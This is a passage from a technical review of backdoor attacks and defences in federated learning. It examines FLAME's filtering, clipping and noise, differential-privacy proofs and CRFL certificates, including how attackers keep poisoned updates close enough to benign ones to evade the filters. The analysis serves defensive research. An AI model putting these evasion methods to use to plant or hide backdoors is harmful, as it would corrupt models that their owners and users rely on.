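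In the oilfield experiment, clipping lowered the overall macro-F1 score only slightly in runs without attackers, from 0.708 to 0.697. The reference length used for clipping was shorter than most honest updates in the early rounds. The score is an average over all the sites' traffic, so it cannot be used to tell whether performance fell more at the unusual sites than at the others.

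## Why some backdoored updates look benign, and what that costs the attacker

An attacker can get past both the direction filter and the clipping bound by sending an update that is not unusually long and points in roughly the same direction as the benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues accept that no filter will catch every such update. Attackers can train their updates to stay close to benign ones. But the closer an update is to a benign one, the less of the backdoor it carries, so the attacker needs more rounds or more clients.

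### What a smaller deviation costs

In the two-gradient model, an update of length 1 that deviates by an angle φ has a backdoor part of length sin φ:

| Angular deviation | Cosine distance from the honest direction | Backdoor part |
|---|---|---|
| 68° | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 37° | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 14° | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 3° | 0.001 | 0.05 |

An attacker who reduces the deviation from 68 to 14 degrees needs about four times as many rounds to move the global model the same distance towards the backdoor, but the cosine distance falls by a factor of about 20. For small angles, the backdoor part of the update is proportional to the angle, while the cosine distance is proportional to its square. The attacker can therefore become much harder to detect with a filter that uses cosine distance, while progress towards the backdoor slows by a smaller factor.

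Fenaux and colleagues describe the same trade-off using the straight-line distance δ between the average malicious update and the average benign one. Filtering or clipping stops the attack if δ is large. If δ is small, the backdoor is only weakly planted, and a server with a little clean data can remove it by briefly training the global model on that data, a step FLAME does not include. An attack can therefore succeed only at intermediate distances, and they conjecture that a suitable pair of defences would leave no distance at which it succeeds.

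*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) gives some evidence that the trade-off between stealth and attack success can be steep. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same records and send the server intermediate outputs of their networks instead of model updates. Two of the attacks limited how unusual these outputs could be, but the outputs were still easy to tell apart from benign ones. More successful attacks were easier to detect, and the most successful ones were almost perfectly detectable. Model updates have a different geometry, so the result may not carry over to them.

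### How much room a defence leaves

Suppose that m of n clients are malicious. The server clips every update to length S and rejects any that points more than θ away from the mean direction of the benign updates, where θ is at most 90 degrees. A malicious update then has a part along the benign direction and a part across it, and the part across it is at most S sin θ long. If all the attackers push the same way, the average moves away from the benign direction by at most

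(m / n) · S · sin θ

Honest clients add nothing to this shift, because the components of their updates perpendicular to their mean cancel out. If 2 of 20 clients are malicious, the clipping bound is 1 and the maximum angle is 60 degrees, the shift is at most 2/20 × sin 60°, or about 0.087 per round.

Tightening the angle from 90 to 60 degrees lowers the limit by only 13%, and halving the limit requires an angle of 30 degrees. Doubling the number of attackers doubles the limit. False rejections also raise it, as they do with clipping alone. If the server accepts only 11 of the 20 clients, including both attackers, the limit becomes 0.16.

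This calculation is an illustration and does not guarantee how any particular defence will perform. No server knows the benign direction exactly, and FLAME has no fixed θ because its clustering finds a new cut-off in every round. The limit is on how far the attacker can move the model, and the distance needed for the attack to succeed depends on the backdoor.

### How disagreement among honest clients widens the angle

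A server that wants to keep honest clients must set θ at least as wide as the angle between a typical honest update and the mean. If N honest updates have equal length and every pair is β apart, that angle satisfies

cos θ = √((1 + (N − 1) cos β) / N)

The table shows this for 18 honest clients and 2 malicious ones, with every update at the clipping bound of 1. The third column is how far the honest updates move the global model in a round, and the last column is the farthest the attackers can shift it.

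| Angle between honest updates | Smallest usable θ | Honest movement | Maximum malicious shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 21° | 0.84 | 0.036 |
| 60° | 43° | 0.65 | 0.069 |
| 80° | 62° | 0.42 | 0.088 |
| 90° | 76° | 0.21 | 0.097 |

Non-IID data increases the angle between honest updates, so the server must accept a wider θ. More importantly, it makes the honest updates cancel one another. The attackers share a goal, so their updates do not cancel. The malicious shift grows from 4% of the honest movement in the first row to 46% in the last.

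Real updates can be close to the last row of the table. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) trained a next-word prediction model on Stack Overflow posts with 50 clients per round, and found from cosine similarities that the clients' updates were almost at right angles to each other on average. Fifty equally long updates at right angles would each be 82 degrees from their mean. The study also found that the length of the average update fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of clients, as expected for perpendicular updates. When clients sent a single gradient instead of training for several steps, the average shrank only slightly as the number of clients grew. Uneven data may therefore not be the only reason honest clients' updates point in different directions, since local training seems to contribute too.

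### Accumulation and forgetting

A shift of 0.087 per round would cover a distance of 1 in 12 rounds if the attackers always took part and honest training never reversed any of it. Suppose instead that honest training removes a fraction r of the accumulated shift in each round. The shift then levels off at

0.087 / r

This distance is 0.43 if r is 20%, 0.87 if r is 10% and 1.7 if r is 5%. A backdoor that needs a distance of 1 would take hold only in the third case. Whether a stealthy attack works can therefore depend more on how quickly the model forgets than on how much the attackers add.

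How fast training removes a backdoor's shift in the parameters depends on the curvature of the honest clients' loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes as the parameters move. *FL-WBC* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much of an attack's effect remains after each round. Along a direction with curvature h, a training step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining shift by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred steps leave 37% of the shift if the curvature is 1, but 99% if it is 0.01. Where the curvature is zero, the honest clients' data has no effect along that direction, and training never undoes the shift.

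Sun, Li and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST by multiplying the honest clients' curvature by the shift each attack caused. After the first attack the result was 3.56, and the attack's effect faded quickly. After the later attacks it was between 0 and 0.07, and the effect lasted. In another experiment, attackers mislabelled ten images, and the server took the median of each parameter instead of the average. The effect took 5 rounds to fade with IID data and 7 with non-IID data, compared with 6 and 8 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the slower fading with non-IID data to clients that have only a few classes and so train only some of the parameters, which leaves more directions with no curvature. Half of the participants were malicious in the attack rounds, so these attacks were far from stealthy, but a small shift should fade or persist for the same reasons.

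Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that small shifts can do lasting harm when a server ignores earlier rounds. Their result covers every aggregation rule that gives the same answer if the clients swap identities between rounds. For any such rule, there is a training problem with a simple bowl-shaped loss on which the expected error never falls below a constant times

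qσ² / μ

where q is the share of malicious clients, σ² the variance of honest gradients and μ the minimum curvature. The attackers hide their changes within the honest variance, so they have more room when σ² is large, and the damage is greater when low curvature does little to correct it. The theorem assumes enough malicious clients, a number that grows slowly with the number of rounds. It concerns the error on the main task, and Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem, so it does not prove that a stealthy backdoor will succeed.

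FLAME keeps no record of clients' past updates, which Nguyen and colleagues present as a strength because the defence does not depend on the same clients returning. They tested FLAME with 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, of whom a random 60 to 90 took part in each round, and the attack success rate was 0% in every round. But without a record, the server cannot detect a client that always pushes slightly in the same direction.

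Karimireddy and colleagues recommend momentum, which averages each client's updates over time. Averaging over 100 rounds shrinks the random part of an honest client's updates to about a tenth of its size, while a steady malicious push keeps its full size. This works best when the same clients keep taking part. In Dao and colleagues' Reddit simulation, the server picks 100 of 83,293 clients each round, so each client would return only about once every 830 rounds.

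### Backdoors on rare inputs

A model forgets a backdoor most slowly when honest clients have no examples that contradict it. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors on inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. They call these inputs edge cases and define them as each having a probability of at most p under the data distribution, for some small p above zero. To backdoor a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains aeroplanes but none from Southwest Airlines, they labelled photos of that airline's planes "truck". For a model that reads handwritten digits, they labelled 7s from old Swedish church records "1".

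To test whether these attacks were strong because the edge-case examples were rare, they gave some of the examples to honest clients with the correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as honest clients held a larger share, but it was still fairly strong when honest clients held half. They suggest that honest training on these examples erases the backdoor. When attackers took part less often, they needed longer to plant the backdoor, but they still succeeded if training ran long enough.

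The backdoor was also easier to plant in a wider image network than in a narrower one. In a sentiment classifier, it took hold easily with layers of 100 or 200 units and less easily with 25 or 50. This is consistent with the curvature account, since a larger network has more parameters that honest data barely affects. Smaller models were also worse at the main task.

Rare inputs help a backdoor last, but they do not make the update look benign. When attackers trained normally on the CIFAR-10 edge cases, their updates were usually large, and Krum and Multi-Krum stopped the attack. When attackers also kept their models close to the global model, they got past every defence that Wang and colleagues tested, though these did not include FLAME, which came later.

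Stricter filtering can backfire by rejecting the honest clients who could correct the backdoor. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photos of the Southwest planes. Krum never selected any of these clients. Multi-Krum sometimes did, but only when several took part in the same round. In another test, one honest client had 588 extra photos of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the global model then did poorly on the WOW planes.

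### What the theorems on detection prove

Wang and colleagues also give three theoretical results on how hard it is to rule out or find a backdoor. All three concern a finished model, not a comparison of client updates.

Their first theorem links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. It assumes a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It also assumes that no layer lengthens the vectors passing through it. For every edge-case input, some change of length less than ε must produce the attacker's label. Finally, the signals that the examples produce at some layer must be linearly independent, meaning that no example's signals are a weighted sum of the others'.

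Under these assumptions, changing the weights of that one layer can plant the backdoor without affecting the output for any ordinary example in the set. The size of the change needed is at most

ε √K / ρ

where K is the number of edge-case inputs and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of signals, which measures how far they are from being linearly dependent. With ε = 0.1, four edge-case inputs and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If an edge case produces almost the same signals as an ordinary example, ρ is close to zero and the limit becomes very large. This is one reason for an attacker to choose inputs that differ from the ordinary ones.

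Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples. But their theorem's requirement of linear independence is strong. A layer that receives 512 signals can meet it for at most 512 examples, including ordinary ones, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem also measures the change by the most it can stretch any vector, not by the L2 norm that a server would clip. Finally, it shows that a backdoored model exists, but not that malicious clients could reach it under a defence.

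The second result is that checking a model for backdoors is NP-hard. The defender has a ReLU network and a function that gives the correct output, and must decide whether the two agree on every input whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, into such a pair. A method that always checked networks quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. This result covers the worst case, and many actual backdoors may be much easier to find.

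The third result concerns searches that use gradients. If inputs are spread evenly over the same range, two networks can have the same outputs and gradients everywhere except in a tiny region. Gradients then can't guide a search that starts outside the region into it. In the proof, the region contains the inputs whose coordinates average at least 1/2, and Wang and colleagues put its probability at no more than e^(−n/2) for n coordinates. That bound is wrong, because the average of evenly spread coordinates is above 1/2 half the time. Any fixed threshold above 1/2 repairs the proof. With a threshold of 0.6, the probability is at most e^(−0.02n), or about two in a billion for 1,000 coordinates. The repaired result still depends on an artificial pair of networks and on evenly spread inputs, and real images aren't evenly spread. A defender who knew what kinds of rare inputs to expect could start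 the search there.

### FLAME's alignment test

In the IoT test where 80 of 200 clients poisoned varying shares of their data, the attackers' aim was to close the gap between malicious and benign updates. Nguyen and colleagues ran this test with the filter alone, which caught none of the attackers, and with the complete defence:

| | Filtering only | Complete FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 0% |
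| Main-task accuracy | 92.0% | 100% |
| Malicious share of rejected models | 0% | 5.7% |
| Honest share of admitted models | 33.0% | 33.3% |

The complete defence stopped the attack even though its filter did hardly any better. Judging by the percentages, the filter still admitted about 75 attackers and only about 38 honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an attack has less impact when the attacker brings malicious updates close to benign ones, and the noise then averages that impact out.

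The first part of this explanation fits the general trade-off but not the result in the first column. With filtering alone, the attack succeeded on every trigger input, so the updates were still strong enough to plant the backdoor. Averaging can't have diluted them much either, because about two thirds of the admitted models were malicious in both runs. With 75 attackers among 113 admitted clients, the limit on their shift is 0.66 · S · sin θ, compared with 0.40 · S · sin θ if the server had accepted everyone.

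Clipping, noise or both must therefore have stopped the attack, but the test doesn't separate their effects. The rise in main-task accuracy suggests that clipping contributed, since random noise is unlikely to make a model more accurate. Under the two-gradient model, though, clipping alone would probably leave much of the backdoor in place. If the clipping bound equals the length of a typical honest update, the attackers' average backdoor part after clipping is about 0.08 of that length when k = 1 and about 0.5 when k = 10. Running the filter and clipping without noise would have shown how much clipping and noise each contributed.

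Nguyen and colleagues found that the complete defence made up for the filter's failure on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, keeping the success rate of the constrain-and-scale attack at 0%. Main-task accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. They attribute this drop to FLAME adding more noise in this case. They measured these results in a round when the global model was close to convergence, so they don't show how much harm admitting these models would do over a whole training run.

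## How noising works and what its proof shows

FLAME's last step deals with malicious updates that pass the filter and are too short for clipping to change much. After averaging the admitted updates, the server adds a small random number to each parameter of the new global model. Nguyen and colleagues present a theorem that this noise removes the remaining backdoors, and a formula for how much noise to add. The formula comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a dataset without revealing any individual's data.

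### Differential privacy and sensitivity

Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of its patients. Anyone who knows all the ages but one can calculate the last one from the average. If the hospital adds a random number to the average before publishing it, the calculation is no longer reliable.

Differential privacy makes this precise. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes O,

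Pr[M(D₁) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ O] + δ

With ε = 0.1, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1, plus the small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

The amount of noise this takes depends on how much one record can change the result. For a function f, the sensitivity is the largest such change:

Δ = max ‖f(D₁) − f(D₂)‖

The usual method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

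σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

*Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) gives this formula for ε between 0 and 1.

In federated learning, a "record" can be everything that one client contributes. If the server clips n updates to length S and averages them, replacing one update moves the average by at most 2S/n. With 100 clients, S = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives σ ≈ 0.19 for every parameter. In a network with 2.7 million parameters, the noise has a length of about 320, while the average update has a length of at most 1. Strong privacy therefore needs far more noise than a model can easily tolerate, unless each round has very many clients.

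### Why privacy should limit a backdoor

The same inequality limits what a poisoned record can do. Suppose that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that labels a particular trigger image as a bird. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, one poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 1.1%. The limit holds for any trigger and any false label, and the defender doesn't have to find the poisoned example.

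But attackers poison more than one example. For k poisoned examples, the factor becomes e^(kε), and the δ term grows too. Ten poisoned examples could raise the probability to about 2.7%. With fifty, the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. The factor grows the same way with the number of malicious clients. With 25, even ε = 1 per client gives a factor of e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

Du and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about ordinary centralised training. Their theorem concerns outliers, examples that the best possible model would fit worse than typical data by at least T. If the training set has n normal examples and c outliers, and every loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − γ the model's loss on an outlier exceeds its average loss on normal data by at least

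T − 2(ξ + √(n(e^ε − 1 + δ)²/2 · ln(2/γ)) + e^(cε) − 1 + c·e^(cε)·δ)

Here ξ measures how far private training falls short of the best model. A large gap means the model has not learned the outliers, which include poisoned examples. More privacy shrinks the later terms but increases ξ, so there is a best amount of noise. The terms with c grow with the number of outliers, so more poisoned examples require a smaller ε.

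The bound is very weak for realistic datasets because of the square root. With 60,000 training examples and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is positive only if ε is below about 0.0015. The theorem also assumes that private training approaches the best model as the dataset grows. Du and colleagues could check this assumption for neural networks only by experiment.

### The first experiments

Du and colleagues tested a backdoor on the MNIST digits. They inverted four pixels in the corner of some training images and raised the label by one, so that a 3 became a 4. During private training, they clipped the gradient of each example to length 1 and added Gaussian noise to the sum. The attack success rates were:

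| Poisoned share of the training data | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 98.1% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Main-task accuracy fell from about 99% to between 97% and 98%. Clipping alone stopped the attack, and adding noise made no visible difference. Clipping without noise gives no differential privacy, so the privacy theorem can't explain the result. A more likely reason is that poisoned examples produce unusually long gradients, and clipping limits each example's gradient separately. A federated server can't clip this way because it receives only the finished update, and it can't rely on a malicious client to clip its own gradients.

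Noise did help in another of their tests. They mixed pictures of letters in with the training digits and tried to detect the letters by their high loss. When letters made up 10% of the training images, the detection score (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 72% with ordinary training, 78% with clipping, and 97% with clipping and strong noise (σ = 10). With σ = 50, training no longer converged well.

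The researchers who proposed model replacement had already added noise when they tested clipping on word prediction. With 5% malicious participants, a clipping bound of 15 and a noise level of 0.1, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. They found the attack more sensitive to clipping than to noise, because planting the backdoor required a large update. Noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced accuracy on the main task.

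Sun and colleagues found that a looser clipping bound of 5 failed to stop the attack, but that adding Gaussian noise of 0.025 to every parameter weakened it without much harm to the main task. They call this "weak" differential privacy because they chose the noise to stop attacks, not to protect data. The paper describes 0.025 as the variance in its text but as the standard deviation in a figure caption, a sixfold difference in the size of the noise. Sun and colleagues left open how to choose the noise level.

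### FLAME's rule

Nguyen and colleagues wanted a rule for the noise level that the server can apply without any data. After averaging, the server computes

σ = λS, where λ = (1/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

and adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to each parameter. S is the clipping bound, the median update length in that round, so the noise shrinks as honest updates get shorter.

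This is the standard formula with S in place of the sensitivity. Theorem 1 of the FLAME paper states that a differentially private model with clipping bound S is "backdoor-free" if the server adds this noise. The proof has four steps:

1. Take the clean data as D₁ and the backdoored data as D₂. Differential privacy makes the outcome of training nearly the same for both, so the backdoor has no effect.
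2. Imagine adding noise to each client's model in proportion to that model's own sensitivity, with standard deviation σᵢ = λΔᵢ.
3. Averaging the noisy models is equivalent to adding noise to the average. Since the n noise vectors are independent, the variance of the combined noise is σ² = λ² · (1/n²) ΣΔᵢ².
4. Replace (1/n²) ΣΔᵢ² by S², which gives σ = λS.

Step 3 is correct, but the replacement in step 4 is not. If all n sensitivities equal S, their squares sum to nS², and dividing by n² leaves S²/n. The standard deviation should then be λS/√n, so with 100 clients FLAME adds ten times as much noise as the argument requires. To get S², each client's sensitivity would have to be √n times the clipping bound.

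This error increases the noise, so it does not make the defence weaker than the argument implies, but it means that the rule does not follow from the proof. The choice of S as the sensitivity is also unproven. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that a model's sensitivity rises with its magnitude, but sensitivity is the largest possible difference between two results, and two updates of length S that point in opposite directions are 2S apart.

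The proof also assumes that the clients are independent, but in FLAME they are not. If one client changes its update, the clusters can change, and the filter may admit different clients. In the worst case, the average of the admitted updates could shift by up to about 2S and point in a completely different direction. A full privacy proof would have to cover the filter and the median as well as the averaging.

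### "Differentially private" and "backdoor-free"

Even with the right sensitivity, step 1 would not prove that the model has no backdoors. The inequality compares datasets that differ in one record, whereas a backdoor attack usually involves many poisoned examples and several clients. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the definition extends to datasets that differ in more records, but this multiplies ε. The theorem includes neither an attack success rate nor the number of malicious clients, so it gives no limit on how strong a remaining backdoor could be.

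Nguyen and colleagues cite Du and colleagues for the claim that noise eliminates backdoors in centralised training, but that work proves a weaker result, a gap in loss under strict conditions. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that no one has a formal proof of this kind for deep networks, even in centralised training, and that they rely on experiments there.

The values of ε in FLAME's experiments settle the matter. They call these standard parameters, but the guarantee is useful only when ε is small. The table adds the value of δ that the formula implies:

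| Task | ε | λ | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,705 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| IoT traffic | 395 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Word prediction | 4,191 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

For the IoT data, which have the smallest ε, e^ε is about 10¹⁷¹. The inequality therefore limits an outcome's probability only if clean training would produce that outcome with a probability below about 10⁻¹⁷¹. For ordinary events, such as a network mislabelling a picture, the limit is far above 100%. The noise formula also holds only for ε between 0 and 1, and the ε values used are well outside that range. Each round of training weakens the guarantee further.

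Lowering ε to 1 on the image task with the same δ would require a λ of about 3.7, which is 3,700 times as much noise. The researchers probably chose λ first and calculated ε from it, since the values of λ are round numbers and those of ε are not. They write that the server can determine the privacy budget empirically. FLAME's noise may still work, but the evidence has to come from experiments.

### How large the noise is

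The noise adds an independent number of typical size σ to each of the model's p parameters, so its total length is about σ√p. Its component along any single direction chosen in advance has a typical size of only σ. For FLAME's three main tasks this gives:

| Task | Parameters | Total length of the noise | Typical component in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 million | 1.6 S | 0.001 S |
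| Reddit | 20 million | 4.5 S | 0.001 S |
| IoT traffic | 507,000 | 7.1 S | 0.01 S |

The noise vector is longer than any client's clipped update, but it is spread over millions of directions, and a backdoor moves the model in only one or a few.

In the earlier example with 2 malicious clients out of 20, the attackers could shift the model by up to 0.087 S per round. On CIFAR-10, the noise in that direction is about 87 times smaller, or 0.001 S, and it pushes the model towards the backdoor as often as away from it. Over 100 rounds with the same S, these random pushes partly cancel and add up to only about 0.01 S, while steady malicious pushes would add up to 8.7 S if honest training reversed none of them. So the noise can't remove a backdoor by moving the model back.

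It could still work in a different way. For a single trigger input, define the margin as the score of the attacker's output minus the highest score of any other output. The backdoor works on this input as long as the margin is positive. If the server changes the parameters by a small vector v, the margin changes by about

g · v + ½ vᵀHv

where g is the gradient of the margin and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the margin curves.

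When v is noise, g · v depends only on the component of the noise along g. This product is positive as often as negative, and its typical size, σ‖g‖, is too small to matter unless the margin was already close to zero or the attackers' shift is almost at right angles to g.

Every direction, by contrast, contributes to the curvature term. Its average is σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. With S = 1 and σ = 0.001, lowering the margin by 1 would require the curvatures to add up to −2 million, or about −0.74 per parameter. Noise could therefore remove a backdoor that works only in a narrow region around the parameters the attacker found. It would leave the main task intact only if the margins on ordinary inputs were much flatter, or if honest training repaired the damage.

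Some indirect evidence suggests that such narrow regions exist. After a single model-replacement attack on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell over the next rounds and then rose again. The attack's designers suggest that most models close to the backdoored one did not contain the backdoor, and that later training moved the global model back to one that did. If so, moving the model can disable a backdoor, but later training may restore it.

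Noise may also gradually weaken a backdoor after the attackers have left. Honest clients repair damage to the main task in each round, but none of them trains on the trigger. In directions where the honest loss is flat, their training removes neither the backdoor nor the accumulated noise. After 100 rounds, this uncorrected noise would be ten times as long as one round's noise, and its average effect through curvature would be a hundred times as large. Attackers who take part in most rounds could keep repairing their backdoor.

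The word-prediction attack is evidence against relying on the total length of the noise to stop a backdoor. The model had 10 million parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 had a length of about 316. That is 21 times the clipping bound of 15, yet the backdoor still worked a quarter of the time.

### What FLAME's tests of noise found

Nguyen and colleagues varied λ on the image and IoT tasks. Higher values reduced both the attack success rate and main-task accuracy. They chose 0.001 for images and 0.01 for IoT traffic, and concluded that the server has to combine noise with other defences.

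Another experiment shows the effect of noise alone. In the IoT task with 40 malicious clients out of 100, they added noise to the average without filtering or clipping:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Attack success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 54.2% |

At the lowest level, noise had no effect on either task. At the levels that stopped the backdoor, it also cost between a third and almost half of the main-task accuracy. So this backdoor was more fragile than the main task, but not by enough for noise alone to separate them. (FLAME needs much less noise once it has filtered and clipped the updates.)

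In another test, attackers added noise to their own models to disguise them from the filter. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.034 changed the cosine distances without significantly reducing the attack success rate. A backdoor in this network can therefore survive a moderate amount of random change to every parameter.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared FLAME with a general defence based on differential privacy, which clips and adds noise but doesn't filter. All of these tests used the constrain-and-scale attack:

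| Dataset | Attack success, clipping and noise | Main-task accuracy, clipping and noise | Main-task accuracy, no attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 14.0% | 18.9% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 78.9% | 92.2% |
| IoT traffic | 14.8% | 82.3% | 100% |

Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 81.9% of trigger inputs for CIFAR-10 and on all of them for the other two datasets. Clipping and noise therefore stopped most of the attack here, unlike in the *FAROS* test on EMNIST, but they also reduced accuracy considerably. As in that test, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the clipping.

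### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a particular prediction. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, developed the first general framework of this kind for backdoors in federated learning. It uses clipping and noise as FLAME does, but in a different way:

1. In each round, the server averages the updates and clips the whole global model, not the individual updates, to a maximum length B.
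2. It adds Gaussian noise to the clipped model and sends it out for the next round. In the final round it only clips.
3. To classify an input, it makes many noisy copies of the final model (1,000 in the experiments) and takes a majority vote.

The proof depends on the vote. If poisoning has moved the final model only slightly, noisy copies of the poisoned and clean models have almost the same distribution. A class that wins by a wide margin with one set of copies must also win with the other. The server can measure this margin on the model it has, even if that model is poisoned.

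For each test input, CRFL calculates a radius. If the trigger is shorter than the radius, the prediction is the same as that of a model trained on clean data. Length here means the L2 norm of the change to an image, so a trigger that turns four black pixels white has length 2 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For R attackers with identical settings, the formula simplifies to

radius = cσ / (R · L · wγτηρ · √P)

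The constant c increases with the margin of the vote, and L measures how much the training gradient changes when the data changes. For each attacker, w is its weight in the average, γ its scaling factor, τ its number of local steps, η its learning rate and ρ the fraction of its data that is poisoned. P is a product over the rounds after the attack, and it shrinks as noise makes the poisoned and clean models harder to tell apart.

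Doubling either the number of attackers or the poisoned data rate halves the radius. Xie and colleagues found that the radius grows with the number of clients, because each attacker then has less weight in the average. But an attacker that uses model replacement scales its update by the number of clients, which makes wγ equal to 1 and cancels this advantage.

In theory, the radius grows without limit as clean training continues, because every factor in P is below 1. In the experiments it did not, which Xie and colleagues attributed to numerical issues. Much of this follows from the formula. If B is five times σ, a thousand clean rounds reduce P by less than 0.1%. P shrinks quickly only when the noise in each parameter is comparable to the permitted length of the entire model, which would probably make the model useless.

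The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The loss must be convex, meaning it has a single valley, which is not true of deep networks. All attackers must attack in the same round and only once, although Xie and colleagues describe how one might extend the analysis to repeated attacks. They tested the framework on logistic regression, a one-layer model, using loan records, MNIST and EMNIST.

The value of L in those experiments accounts for a change to the input but not to its label. This omits an important part of most backdoor attacks, because the false label makes poisoned gradients long. In the green-car example, the attacker changes only the label. Xie and colleagues note that L can be generalised to include labels, but their reported radii don't account for label changes.

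More training noise gave larger radii but lower accuracy. Fang and Chen (2023) found in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* that, on deep image classifiers, enough CRFL noise to stop a strong attack in most rounds cut main-task accuracy by nearly half.

### A valid proof from differential privacy

Differential privacy can provide a real certificate if ε is small and the classifier votes over many random outcomes. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) develops this approach for centralised training. The defender clips gradients and adds noise during training, then adds noise to each test image. The certificate covers both parts of a backdoor attack, in which the attacker can add or remove up to R training examples and change the test image by up to a set length.

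In simplified form, such a proof requires training and testing together to be (ε, δ)-private for the whole permitted attack, including all R examples. If the attacker's output has probability q without the attack, it then has probability at most e^ε · q + δ with it. The vote is safe as long as this bound is below one half.

The defender has to estimate q by training many models. If none of 1,000 models gives the attacker's output, q is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which is enough to certify an ε of up to about 5. To certify FLAME's smallest ε, 395, this way, the defender would have to train more than 10¹⁷¹ models.

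The framework improves on this simple bound by using the full range of valid (ε, δ) pairs instead of one, so it can combine different kinds of noise without losing much precision. The paper also corrects an earlier certificate that ignored how sensitivity grows with the number of changed examples.

The same framework covers a method that splits the training data into parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. With 100 parts, ten changed examples can affect at most ten of the models, however the attacker changes those examples. Adding noise to the test image extends the guarantee to triggers.

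The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper lists as limitations that the method requires training many models and reduces accuracy. The number of cases to check also grows with R. In federated learning, the server can't force a malicious client to clip the gradient of every example, which the proof for noisy training requires. A certificate for a limited number of changed examples also gives little protection when the attacker controls a client's entire dataset.

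## What the three defences achieve together

FLAME's filter doesn't check the length of an update and clipping doesn't change its direction, so an attacker can get past either one on its own. Noise works without detecting the attack, but enough noise to stop a strong backdoor also ruins the model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore filter and clip the updates first, which weakens the attack enough that a small amount of noise can remove what is left of the backdoor.

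### Why the steps come in this order

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a simpler defence than FLAME that filters by direction but does not clip. The server sorts clients into two groups by cosine similarity and averages the larger group. Attackers who amplify their updates can stay in that group and do damage through the length of their updates alone. Clipping the updates that pass the filter prevents this.

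The server could clip before filtering if the filter compares updates, because clipping doesn't change an update's direction and the filter would form the same groups. But a filter that compares whole models, as FLAME's printed formula does, would lose information. A scaled-up update moves the whole model far from the others, and clipping first would reduce that distance.

The noise has to come last because it would hide the directions that the filter relies on. On CIFAR-10, FLAME's noise is about 1.6 times as long as the clipping bound S. If two clients sent identical updates of length S, and the server added separate noise of that size to each, the cosine between the updates would drop from 1 to

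1 / (1 + 1.6²) ≈ 0.28

On the IoT data, where the noise is 7.1 times as long as S, the cosine between identical updates would be about 0.02, so they would look unrelated. Averaging would also shrink any noise the server added beforehand. With 100 clients, the average of their separate noise vectors is a tenth as long as each one.

### Theorem 2

FLAME's noise formula, which Theorem 1 is meant to justify, sets a higher noise level when sensitivity is higher. According to Theorem 2, backdoored models have high sensitivity if they have large magnitudes or a large angular deviation from benign models. If so, filtering removes, and clipping shrinks, the models that would require the most noise.

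The proof covers a linear model, whose output is the product of a weight vector w and an input x:

f(w; x) = w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a poisoned model has a high sensitivity because a backdoor that changes either ‖w‖ or θ also changes the output. But their θ is the angle between the weights and an input, while the filter measures the angle between two clients' models.

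A version with the right angle is easy to write down. For two weight vectors w and w′, the outputs on the same input differ by at most

‖x‖ · ‖w′ − w‖

If the vectors have lengths a and b and the angle between them is φ, then

‖w′ − w‖² = a² + b² − 2ab cos φ

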